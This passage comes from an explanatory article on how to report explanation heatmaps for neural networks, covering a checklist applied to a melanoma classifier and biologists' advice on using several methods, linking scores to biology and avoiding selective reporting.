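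| 7. Approximation and randomness | The total is within 1% of the correct value. Across ten new draws of baselines, the top square's score averages 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Random seeds are in the published code. |
| 8. Randomisation test | The average correlation with heatmaps from 20 random networks is 0.06 with signs and 0.21 without. |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | On 300 held-out photographs, the difference between the two deletion curves is 1.9 for the method, 0.8 for an edge map and 0.0 for random rankings. Shifting the photograph by one pixel leaves a correlation of 0.91. |
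| 10. Known weaknesses | Blends of two photographs are off-distribution. Neighbouring squares are partly redundant. Skin tone and lighting may act as suppressors. |

With these entries, another researcher could repeat the analysis and challenge its choices. The entries support the claim that the highest-ranked squares generally affect this network's output more than edges do, but they don't show which property of the mole affected the output, or whether doctors could use that property to recognise melanoma.

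Sarpong and Commey call their checklist a proposal rather than an agreed standard, and their own examples show how easily an entry can be too brief. For an image classifier, they report "pixel-level attribution" under the second item but don't say whether the heatmap keeps the signs or smooths the scores, which the item requires them to state. They also report that the method passed the randomisation test but give no figure, so a reader can't tell whether the heatmaps depend on the learned weights or are simply noisy.

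### What biologists add

For computational biology, Chen and colleagues recommend using several explanation methods with varied settings rather than relying on one. For example, the paper on Enformer, a network that predicts gene activity from DNA, compares attention scores, gradients and the effects of altering the input.

They also want researchers to connect the scores to biology. A score for each DNA base is not very informative by itself, so a program such as TF-MoDISco collects high-scoring stretches from many sequences and groups them into recurring patterns. Researchers can then compare these patterns with known binding sites. For images of cells, they need to turn highlighted pixels into properties that a biologist can name.

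Finally, Chen and colleagues warn against showing only selected results, such as the DNA regions where high scores match known patterns or the top genes that earlier studies had already found. They recommend measuring agreement over the whole data set, reporting the exceptions and checking stability. They praise the developers of BPNet, a network that predicts where proteins bind to DNA, for reporting all 51 patterns they found and justifying which ones they kept.

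If an explanation matches known biology, that supports a claim about biology more than a claim about the model. When a network relies on a laboratory artefact, a faithful explanation will not match known biology.

The checklist makes a single analysis reproducible, but it doesn't require a second explanation method or an account of how the researchers chose their examples. Chen and colleagues ask for both, but give less detail about baselines, target outputs and numerical error. A researcher who follows both sets of advice should also report the model's accuracy on held-out data, the exact claim that the explanation is meant to support, and the evidence for any association or cause outside the model. A simple rule for the pictures is to choose the cases at random before computing the heatmaps and to include some that the network got wrong.
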